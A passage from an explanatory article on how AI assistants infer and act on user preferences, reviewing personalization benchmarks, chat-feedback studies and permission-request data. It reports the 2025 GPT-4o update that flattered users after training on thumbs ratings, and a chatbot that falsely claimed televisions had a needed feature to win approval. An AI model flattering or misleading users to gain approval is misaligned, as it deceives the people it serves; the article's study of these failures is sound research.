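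The last check is possible only when the right occasion arises, which may not happen during five days of screenshots. The researchers also did not return months later to see which statements still held. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how often people recognized themselves in a description, not how often the program could predict people's behavior in a new situation.

### Acting on an inferred preference

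Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether an assistant can use what it infers. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents requests that are incomplete without knowledge of the user. For example, an agent has to find the travel time from Cornell Tech to the Empire State Building, and the correct answer depends on whether the user drives, walks or cycles. The agent has recordings of the user's earlier sessions on a shopping site, a map and a discussion forum.

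The benchmark has 480 tasks for ten invented users, each with 12 preferences. To make a recording, the researchers told another AI agent to act on one preference, and then removed the instruction. At test time, a search finds the two recordings that look most relevant to the request. A small language model infers a preference from them, and the main agent uses that preference to carry out the task. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six models tested, succeeded.

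| Information available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| The request only | 7.71% |
| Recordings from a user with contrary preferences | 7.50% |
| The user's own recordings | 15.62% |
| All 12 of the user's true preferences | 68.33% |
| Only the true preferences that the task requires | 82.92% |

The second row is a control of the kind the email study lacked. Someone else's recordings did not help, so the modest gain in the third row came from information about the individual. The last two rows show that even with a complete and correct list of preferences, the agent often failed to pick out the ones that applied. In one case, an agent looking for a computer mouse ignored the user's preference for gaming products and applied a general filter instead.

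The results also help separate failures of inference from failures of execution. The search found the right recording for 71.88% of the tasks. In only 27.71% did Gemini 3 Pro then behave in a way that fitted the true preference, and it completed 47.37% of those. In numbers of tasks, this comes to:

| Outcome for Gemini 3 Pro | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Behavior fitted the preference, task succeeded | 63 |
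| Behavior fitted the preference, task failed | 70 |
| Behavior did not fit, task succeeded anyway | 12 |
| Behavior did not fit, task failed | 335 |

In about 83% of the 405 failures, therefore, the agent's behavior did not fit the preference. In the other 17%, the agent failed only in execution, such as by clicking the wrong thing, going in circles or not stopping once it had the answer. The share due to inference may be lower than 83%, because the judge saw only what the agent did. An agent that inferred the right preference but couldn't find the right menu might appear to have inferred the wrong preference. Stronger models have appeared since, and they probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

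The models found it much easier to apply facts about the user than the user's ways of doing things. Averaged over three models, the models' behavior matched the user's location in 75% of tasks and phone model in 70%, but matched the preferred way of sorting products in only 1.7% and of filtering them in 3.3%. A personal rule such as "look at the cheapest first" is more like a policy than an address is. One reason for the difference is that sorted and filtered pages can look alike in a screenshot, so the evidence is in which button the user clicked. Saving items to a wish list or a cart was an exception, at 63%, perhaps because there were only two options.

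But the benchmark also rewards hasty conclusions. Each preference appears in only one recording, so an agent that sees one bicycle route has to conclude that the user prefers cycling. A real person might have cycled that day because her car was at the garage. In a separate check, two people identified the preference behind a recording about 86% of the time, which shows that the recordings contain evidence of the preferences. But they already knew that each recording expressed a preference.

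### Spicy food after a tooth extraction

The other benchmark tests whether an assistant connects facts that seem unrelated. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes spicy food, has had a wisdom tooth removed, and asks for dinner. An assistant will typically order something spicy, although it can recall the extraction if asked. The user still likes spicy food but has a temporary reason to avoid it.

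Their benchmark, IBA-Bench, contains 6,962 tasks for invented users with long conversation histories, in which only about one turn in a hundred is relevant. Each task has several hidden requirements, and the score is the percentage the assistant meets. The scores are therefore not comparable with those in AdaptArena, where each task either succeeds or fails.

GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9. The researchers' own system, IBA-Agent, raised DeepSeek's score to as much as 81.9. It searches the history several times, with separate searches for such things as habits, past corrections and preferred trade-offs, then works out how the results should affect the task before acting. On a 1,000-task test, a version of this system scored 78.8. The score fell to 70.5 without the more thorough search and to 76.3 without the step that applies the preferences to the task.

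Every model that Song and colleagues compared was better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them. AdaptArena separates inference from execution, and this failure falls between the two. The assistant can state the relevant fact and can order soup, but it doesn't use the fact when it chooses the meal.

Language models judged whether the answers met each requirement, and the scores depend heavily on which model was the judge. GPT-5.1's answers scored 59.8 with one judge and 76.7 with another. IBA-Agent came first with all three judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. Language models also wrote the histories, which may be more orderly than a real person's.

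Some preferences remained hard to apply even with IBA-Agent. When one user went from three meals a day to four, which means rearranging the whole day, it still produced a diet plan with three. It did follow another user's switch from opening articles with an opinion to opening them with a personal story, which affects only one paragraph.

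## What momentary feedback reveals in a million ChatGPT conversations

An assistant could suggest a dinner and see whether the user approves, instead of having to connect her taste for spicy food with her wisdom tooth. How well this works depends on how often people say what they think of an answer and how reliably their approval indicates a good one.

WildChat is a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) explains that its users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how these users responded to the answers they received.

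### Rare praise and frequent correction

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort every message after the first in a conversation into one of four types. The shares below also include the first requests.

| Type of message | Share of user messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | The user asks for 20 summer camp themes |
| New request | 40.40% | After asking how to talk to a girl he likes, the user asks for English lessons |
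| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% | The user asks for 20 more themes and adds "make them creative" |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% | The user asks for 20 more again |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | "Thank you" |

Apart from first requests, which can't be feedback, 1.7% of messages were positive and 36% were new attempts with feedback, or about 21 such attempts for every positive message.

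Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often just leave, so rare praise doesn't mean few users approved. Their count probably misses many of these users. If 27% of the counted messages were first requests, the counted conversations averaged 3.7 user messages, while conversations in the whole collection averaged only 2.54 turns. The count therefore seems to leave out conversations that ended after one answer, including those in which that answer was what the user wanted.

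Corrections also contain more information than praise. The user who wrote "Thank you" had asked about the difference between Hinduism and Buddhism, and the thanks don't show whether the user liked the answer's accuracy, length or tone. "Make them creative" identifies what was missing. Another user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". The original request had no plus sign, but the complaint shows that the user wanted at least 2,000 words.

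But most corrections apply only to the task at hand. Someone who wants creative camp themes may still want a plain packing list. To learn a standing preference, an assistant would have to see similar corrections in several unrelated tasks.

### What the classifier did not see

GPT-4o received only two of the user's requests and not the answer between them, so it had to infer from their wording whether the later one was a correction. In one case, a user asked about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in an invented world, then asked how its different social classes saw the practice. GPT-4o labeled the second request as another attempt with feedback, but the user may have found the first answer interesting and wanted to know more. Jin and colleagues do not report comparing the labels with human judgments.

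*WildReward* (2026) reports a similar count, in which another model labeled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The share of praise is nearly the same in both counts, but the share of dissatisfaction differs widely. Jin and colleagues' two kinds of new attempt together make up 43% of follow-up messages, more than twice the negative share in *WildReward*. Part of the difference comes from the categories, since a request for more detail can be a new attempt without being a complaint.

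Liu and colleagues labeled 109 conversations by hand, some from WildChat and some from a site where people compare models, and also found that praise was rare. When two of them labeled the same conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of Jin and colleagues' classifier, matched the hand labels only 55.4% of the time. The finding that praise is rare is therefore well supported, but the 26.51% figure for corrections could be far off.

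Some of the praise was also insincere or misplaced. Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model for answering an inappropriate request, or who used praise to encourage it to carry out a harmful one. An assistant that treated every compliment as an endorsement of its work would misread these users.

### Lasting preferences in 5,000 histories

Jin and colleagues also tried to find out what users prefer in general. They gave a language model each user's past messages and asked it for up to five points on how that user likes the assistant to respond. They then counted preferences on four dimensions of style for 5,000 randomly chosen users.

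| Dimension | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Length | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and humorous, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

A model wrote these summaries, and the researchers did not ask the users whether they were right, so the summaries suggest but don't show that a model can infer a lasting preference from most people's messages. The instructions also didn't mention that a user might have no general preferences. And a model can mistake what a task requires for what the user prefers. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for job applications, which have to be formal, will seem to prefer formal language.

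Some users' preferences varied by domain. They wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, for example, but quick takeaways in everyday advice, so a single label such as "concise" or "expansive" would be wrong for them in one domain or the other. Other users' needs changed over time.

Jin and colleagues tested the summaries on the last five conversations from each of 100 users, which they had held back. They had models answer the users' messages again, and OpenAI's o3 compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. One specially trained model won 62.5% of the comparisons on how well the answer fitted the user's preferences when it had a summary of the user's earlier conversations, up from 54.6% without it. Its win rate on following the request itself fell from 45.5% to 44.5% with the summary.

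However, o3 judged the fit against its own summary of the same history, written from the same instructions. The gain shows that the answers matched a model's descriptions of the users, which the users themselves might have disagreed with.

Even an accurate summary of this kind would reveal little about a person's plans. A preference for short answers can be a policy if the user intends it to apply generally. But an assistant can know that a user wants structured, expert-level answers about visas without knowing whether she has decided to emigrate.

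### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can collect many more endorsements by adding rating buttons. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings to train an update to GPT-4o. The update reached all users on April 25, 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

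OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

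Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. OpenAI had used momentary approval both to train the model and to test the result, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem with training on approval.

OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse. Knowing more about a user doesn't help her if the assistant uses that knowledge to win her approval. But OpenAI trained one model on ratings from many people, so the episode is weaker evidence about an assistant that learns from a single user.

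### How coding agents' users answer permission requests

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to defend replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. It acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the requests.

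An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, and during each session the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers approved the command 86.4% of the time. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.

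At these rates, an approval can reveal little about whether a user would object to a request on reflection. A rejection is more informative, as in the ChatGPT conversations. Suppose a user would object, on reflection, to one request in ten, and that she approves 86.4% of those requests, as the testers did, and 97% of the others. After she approves a request, the probability that she would object to it on reflection falls only from 0.10 to 0.09, but after she rejects one, it rises to 0.33.

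Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for its work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, and a rejection may only mean that the user wants a change. But we would also expect this gap if people think harder about a plan than about a single step.

Many users replaced the separate decisions with a rule. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned permission requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this type. About half had written their own rules allowing certain commands. An assistant doesn't have to infer a policy that is stated in a rule. But 43% of users had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Some of them may have only wanted to stop the interruptions.

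### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model searched these for signs that the assistant could distort the user's beliefs or make value judgments or personal decisions for her, for example by writing every message she sent to a romantic partner. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than average.

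The model also screened for signs that harm had occurred. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Thumbs-up ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values in this way, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because most of them still held those beliefs.

This pattern suggests, but doesn't establish, that people approve of some help when they receive it and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues compared different groups of conversations and did not follow the same users over time. They could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, and a user who came back to complain may have rated the conversation after complaining. They also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer. Someone might have a policy of letting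 an assistant write her difficult messages, and approve of each message for that reason.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate ratings with outcomes more directly, though mostly with simulated customers. A chatbot advised each customer on what to buy. The outcome was scored −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a feature they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

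When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average outcome fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. Satisfaction and outcomes both improved when the chatbot was instead trained on ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulation of what they would get. The researchers report that both also improved for real people in an online study.

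Showing these customers the outcome corrected their ratings because they wanted the same thing throughout and only lacked information. It would not be enough for someone like Alice at the doughnut shop, who knows what she is getting and gives in anyway.

### The guest who keeps eating potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

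They model such conflicts on online platforms, where a user looks at one item after another. An impulsive part of the user, "system 1", moves on to another item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective part, "system 2", can end the session only when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it anticipates system 1's behavior, as Beth anticipated her own behavior when she took the longer route.

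The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item attracts system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which costs *W* in lost time. If the user visits at all, the expected benefit and the expected length of the session are

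benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

Both formulas start with the items the user is glad to see. The extra items reduce the benefit but increase the length, and the platform observes only the length. The table shows some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
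| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 items | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 items | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from five items to eight can't tell from their length whether the user's benefit has risen to 8 or fallen to 2. The example's main result is that if the platform keeps making content more moreish as long as sessions get longer, it ends up at the point where the user gains nothing from visiting. Making the content slightly more moreish still causes the user to quit abruptly, which a platform that took longer sessions as a sign of growing satisfaction wouldn't expect.

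Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can indicate benefit. If system 1 plays no part, longer sessions in these examples mean happier users, just as a host can safely refill a bowl of salad. In another example, more moreish content is also more valuable to system 2. Engagement and benefit rise together at first, but users get no benefit when engagement is at its maximum.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective preferences are the user's real ones. In Bratman's account, by contrast, a person's present ranking can legitimately override an earlier policy. The formulas also describe only what people do when nobody asks them anything. A user who scrolls for an hour might readily say "no" if asked whether they were glad they stayed.

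### The case for asking in the moment

Asking the user for approval, as in "Is nine on Thursday all right?", can get an immediate answer, whereas inferring a rule from her refusals could take months.

Her answer is also specific to the case. She may know that an old friend will be at the meeting, or that her daughter's school is closed that day, and she can take this into account without explaining it to the assistant. Jin and colleagues see a similar advantage in conversational feedback, which concerns a particular answer and what the user needs at that point. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said its thumbs ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

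Above all, asking leaves the decision with the user. An assistant that declines the meeting because of a rule it inferred has decided for her, and she may have given up that rule or never had it. In Shaikh and colleagues' email study, people judged about a quarter of the inferred statements false, so an assistant that overrode a clear "yes" on such evidence would often be wrong. Sharma and colleagues, who documented the regretted messages, also warn that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering her, even when the substitution is well-intentioned.

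These advantages depend on the user thinking about the question, and she is less likely to do that if the assistant asks too often. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the requests accumulated. A calendar assistant might therefore do better to show her a proposed schedule for the whole week, with the nine o'clock meeting marked, than to ask about every invitation.

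## Standing rules that users never state

An assistant that knows its user takes no meetings before ten doesn't have to ask about every early invitation. In assistant benchmarks, a standing rule is a stable preference or constraint like this one that should govern a recurring decision. But people mostly use chatbots for tasks like polishing an email or translating a message, and seldom state their general preferences. The assistant then has to infer the rule from past conversations or think to ask about it.

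### Clues in everyday requests

*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests what models can infer from conversations with 1,000 invented users. In one conversation, a user asks for help with an email that mentions frequent sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. The user has a pollen allergy but never says so. Later, the user makes a request to which the allergy is relevant, and the model chooses among four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user.

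Versions of GPT-5 chose the right answer 40% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives a lower range, 37% to 48%, for frontier models.) The models could find the email but often didn't work out what it implied. Length was not the main difficulty, since accuracy did not improve significantly when the researchers cut the history to a quarter of its length by removing unrelated mathematics and programming.

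Accuracy also depended on how typical the preference was. To classify preferences, the researchers showed a model each preference by itself, asked what sort of person would have it, and compared the answer with the actual user.

| Type of preference | Accuracy, all models combined |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype of such a user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Defies the stereotype | 33.0% |

The models seem to have relied partly on what people of a certain kind usually like. This is a serious weakness for learning someone's own rules, because a rule is most worth knowing when it differs from what an observer would assume. Accuracy was only 17.5% when the model had to recognize that a preference in the conversation belonged to someone else, such as the writer of a message the user had pasted in.

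Jiang and colleagues got better results by training a small model to read the history in pieces and keep a summary of the user of at most about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), without seeing the question in advance. The model scored 55.2%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. But its 18,000 training examples came from the same process as the test, so it may have learned how GPT-5, which wrote the conversations, tends to hide clues.

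A user's choices can also provide clues to unstated rules. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, give the example of a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. When the user then asks for a flight without naming a class, the assistant has to fill in "economy", although no earlier session involved a flight.

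The benchmark has 4,695 such requests. The table shows average scores for five models when the request itself contained no hints. Scores are out of 100, with penalties for missing and incorrect settings.

| Earlier uses of the missing setting | Model reads the full history | Model uses a checked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 49.2 | 77.6 |
| One | 39.2 | 71.7 |
| None, as with the flight | 17.5 | 32.3 |

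The checked summary comes from a method called PREFINE. After each session, a language model proposes a description of what the user prefers. A second step compares that description with everything the user has done so far and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. The comparison matters more than the revision. In a test with three models, repeated revision scored 13.4 without the comparison and 57.9 with it.

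As the flight example shows, the assistant needs more than a list of past choices. It has to identify what those choices have in common and decide whether that pattern applies to a new kind of choice. Every method did worse when the history also included choices that conflicted with the pattern, as a real person's history would.

Yoon and colleagues created some of their users by joining dialogues that had no recorded connection, then labeled each user with the preference that fit the combined choices. Volunteers who checked the groupings mostly agreed that such choices express the same preference. That makes the groupings reasonable, but it doesn't show that real travelers who choose cheap restaurants also fly economy. A user who makes a run of cheap choices could also have either a policy of thrift or a plan to save for a house, and a user with such a plan might happily pay for a better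 seat once they had saved enough.

### Remembering an allergy and recommending peanuts

An assistant may infer a preference and then fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives an example in which a user's email reveals a peanut allergy and the assistant stores it correctly. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the assistant recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

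The researchers measured this kind of failure by testing the same preference in two ways. For the user with the pollen allergy, the first test is the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The second is a request for a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. The assistant passes the second test if its answer accounts for the allergy in a way that an answer without memory of the user does not.

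The test covered 1,000 preferences, each in three versions. The user states the preference outright, mentions a sign of it in passing, or has a conversation about related matters without naming it. These are the results for Mem0, a system that extracts and stores short facts from conversations.

| How the preference came up | Remembered | Remembered and used | Share of remembered preferences used |
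|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 977 | 704 | 72% |
| Mentioned in passing | 309 | 141 | 46% |
| Implied by the whole conversation | 523 | 242 | 46% |

A passing mention, such as the tea-house email, was harder to remember than a preference the user never named, probably because nothing else in the conversation drew attention to the passing mention. Someone who asks about outdoor festivals, watery eyes and tablets that won't cause drowsiness gives several clues to the same allergy without naming it.

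Feng and colleagues then looked at the 722 cases in which Mem0 remembered a preference but didn't use it. In 31% of them, supplying the original conversation was enough to correct the answer, so the system had failed to find that conversation. In 53%, the assistant answered correctly only when the preference was stated explicitly. In the remaining 16%, it didn't follow the preference even then.

The direct question is easier because it mentions allergies, whereas a request for a picnic spot leaves the system to make that connection unprompted. In Song and colleagues' example, the assistant failed to make such a connection when it ordered spicy food after a tooth extraction. A calendar assistant likewise has to notice that a rule about mornings applies when a colleague writes "first thing on Thursday".

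Mem0 ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, was given the whole history and used about two-thirds of what it remembered. Health-related preferences were the least likely to affect the answers of the systems with added memory. The test includes only requests where the preference is relevant, so it wouldn't detect an assistant that mentioned the allergy in every reply.

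### ATRBench and the crowded invitation

A user may also have a rule that never comes up in conversation, even indirectly. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant asks about such rules before it needs them. Its benchmark, ATRBench, has 20 simulated users with 284 hidden standing rules in total, covering travel, reservations, shopping, scheduling, office work and messages. The assistant may ask questions during 568 ordinary sessions, two for each rule. It is then tested once on each rule, with the user absent.

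One user in their paper avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. The benchmark would handle this rule as follows:

1. **An ordinary task.** The user asks for help with something related, such as finding a small exhibition to visit. The assistant can complete the task without knowing the rule.
2. **A chance to ask.** The assistant may add a question about the future, such as "Are there kinds of events I should turn down for you?"
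3. **The answer.** One language model decides whether this is a question about a standing rule, and another looks for a hidden rule that answers it. If there is one, the simulated user gives a prepared reply to the effect of "I avoid crowded or loud events." If not, the reply is "no strong preference there - your call".
4. **The test.** An invitation to a crowded event arrives while the user is away. The assistant has the transcripts of all the earlier sessions but can't ask anything more. It passes if it declines. If it accepts, it fails, even if it later tries to cancel.

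An assistant that never asked would probably accept the invitation, because that is the natural choice for someone with no known objection. The researchers designed every rule to differ from what a helpful assistant would do by default. Before including a test, they checked that a model usually passed when it knew the rule and usually failed when it didn't.

The experiment tested eight models under four conditions. In the first, the instructions did not mention standing rules. In the second, the instructions allowed the model to ask about rules that might be useful later, and reminded it that questions use up some of the user's patience. In the third, the instructions told the model to ask one such question per session. In the fourth, the model skipped the sessions and was given the relevant rule directly. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

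| Model | No mention of rules | May ask | Told to ask each session | Knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
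| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

Prompting improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score the most, from 20.1% to 32.0% when it was allowed to ask questions. That gain closed 15.5% of the gap to its score when it was given the rule.

When models were allowed to ask questions but not told to, six of the eight asked at most 0.14 per session, or about four over a user's 28 sessions. When told to ask, seven of the eight asked about once per session (MiniMax M2.7 still rarely asked), but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions uncovered a rule. A user therefore answered about 28 questions, two or three of which were useful. In principle, 14 well-chosen questions would have uncovered all of an average user's rules.

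The models asked better questions when they could decide when to ask. Claude Opus 4.7 asked few questions on its own initiative, but 22.4% of them were about an unstated rule, compared with 8.9% when it had to ask in every session. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing what to ask.

The models had less trouble using the answers. The four that learned more than a handful of rules when free to ask correctly applied 78% to 100% of the rules they learned. The prepared replies state each rule in plain words, and each rule settles a single choice, such as whether to accept or decline. Mem0 also did best with preferences that users had stated outright.

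The scoring may slightly understate how often the models asked good questions. Across all sessions, they asked 4,838 questions about standing rules, and the matching model matched 479 of them (10%) to a rule. A hand check of 200 of its decisions suggests that it missed some valid matches and that the true share was closer to 12%. When it missed a match, the simulated user said it had no strong preference, even though it had one.

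### What the simulated users' behavior left out

The low scores without asking do not show that unstated rules are hard to infer from behavior, because most of the ordinary sessions contained little evidence of the hidden rules. Wu and colleagues generated those sessions without reference to the rules. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 rules and found that no session stated or strongly implied any of them. For 19 of them, the user's tasks included at least two choices that fitted the rule.

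A real person who avoids crowds would usually leave more evidence. She might decline concerts, ask restaurants for a quiet table and go to the supermarket early on Sundays. An assistant with access to her mail and calendar could start to suspect the rule without asking. ATRBench deliberately removes most of this evidence to measure asking in isolation.

The choice of rules also lowers the scores, because the benchmark excludes rules that an assistant would follow by accident, such as accepting most invitations. The scores therefore don't measure how often an assistant would go wrong with a typical person. Even among the rules it includes, the default mattered more in some areas than others. Without any mention of rules, the models passed 48% of the tests about messages but only 8% of those about shopping.

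The simulated users are also easier to question than real people because they always answer a matching question clearly and correctly, whereas a real user may not know her own rule or may describe the person she would like to be. But a question can reveal at most one rule, which makes the simulated users harder to question in another way. A real user asked "What should I know about how you like to spend your evenings?" might mention crowds, late nights and her Thursday choir practice in a single reply.

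Real rules also have exceptions. The user who avoids crowds may still want to attend her sister's wedding, and her rule about loud events may conflict with a policy of never missing a friend's birthday. In ATRBench, each test has one rule and one correct action, and the rules never change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can depend on context, conflict or change, so a single correct answer may not exist. An assistant that learned "no crowded events" and declined the wedding invitation would pass a test written this way, even if the user wanted to go.

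### When a question is worth asking

Asking about a rule has an immediate cost and only a possible benefit. Wu and colleagues express the trade-off as

V(π) = E[U(τ; I\*, π)] − C(π).

Here π is the assistant's rule for choosing actions, including when to ask questions and what to ask. τ is a future task, drawn from those this user is likely to bring, and I\* is her actual preferences. U is how well the assistant does the task by those preferences, E is the average over future tasks, and C is the burden its questions place on the user. The assistant can't calculate V because it knows neither I\* nor which tasks will come up.

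It can make a rough estimate for a single question. Suppose that

- the probability that the question reveals a rule is *h*,
- the rule will matter on *n* later occasions when the assistant can't reach the user,
- knowing the rule reduces the probability of a mistake by *g* on each occasion, and
- each mistake costs the user *L* minutes.

The question then saves an average of *h* × *n* × *g* × *L* minutes, and is worth asking if that outweighs the time it takes and the annoyance it causes. For the rule about crowded events, suppose *h* is 0.1, about the rate in ATRBench, and there will be four such invitations. If knowing the rule reduces the probability of a mistake from 0.8 to 0.1, and withdrawing an acceptance takes 20 minutes, the expected saving is 0.1 × 4 × 0.7 × 20, or 5.6 minutes. That justifies a question that takes half a minute. If the question were about the font for four documents,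 and each mistake took a minute to fix, the expected saving would be about 17 seconds, and the assistant should not ask it.

The estimate counts only occasions when the user is out of reach. If an invitation can wait until she is back, the assistant can ask her about that event then, although ATRBench doesn't allow this. The case for asking early is strongest for decisions that can't wait, such as accepting the last available hotel room.

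ATRBench reports how many questions a model asks but doesn't lower the score for asking them. For the seven models that obeyed the instruction to ask every session, pass rates were on average about seven percentage points higher than with no instruction. For a user with 14 rules, that is one more correct decision for about 28 questions. Few people would accept that, but the benchmark tests each rule only once, and a real rule about crowds might matter for years.

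Such questions take the user's time, and Wu and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to ask them could also become intrusive or collect more personal information than it needs. Inference raises a similar concern, since a user may not want a profile of preferences she never stated. Yoon and colleagues recommend letting users read and correct the assistant's description of them, which would also give them a chance to state exceptions.

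### Choosing which plan to ask about

An assistant can ask better questions if it first narrows down the person's possible plans by watching. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for this, using a program in which students run simulated chemistry experiments. A student has to find out which of four substances react. She can test them in pairs, or mix all four in one flask and see what is left. If she starts by mixing A and B, she could be following either plan.

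Students also explore, make mistakes and pursue several goals at once, so the number of possible explanations grows quickly. In this program, seven observed actions were consistent with more than 11,000 explanations on average. Asking a student to describe everything she intends would take too long and lead to errors. If she were asked whether one complete explanation is right, she would usually say no, which would rule out only that explanation.

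Mirsky and colleagues therefore ask about one plan at a time, such as "Are you going to test the substances in pairs?" Many explanations may include that plan, so either answer can rule out many of them. The method repeats this until only one explanation remains or there is nothing left to ask.

When the method eliminates explanations, it has to allow for plans with details not yet filled in. If the student says yes, it keeps every explanation that could still develop into testing in pairs, including an incomplete one in which she will mix A with something unspecified. If she says no, it removes the explanations that already include testing in pairs, or a more detailed version of it, but keeps the incomplete one. If her answers are correct, the method never discards an explanation that could still turn out to be right.

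To choose the next question, the researchers compared asking about the most probable plan with asking about the one that offers the greatest information gain. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the answer is always truthful and *p* is the probability of "yes", it equals

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. It is highest, at one bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. In tests on artificial data and on records of real students' work, choosing by information gain required significantly fewer questions than the alternatives.

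The same formula applies to the user who declined three early meetings. In the original calculation, the probabilities after she declined were 0.45 for a policy, 0.45 for a temporary reason and 0.10 for neither. Asking "Is that just this week?" has an information gain of 0.99 bits. Asking whether she had no interest in those three meetings gains only 0.47 bits, because the answer is probably no.

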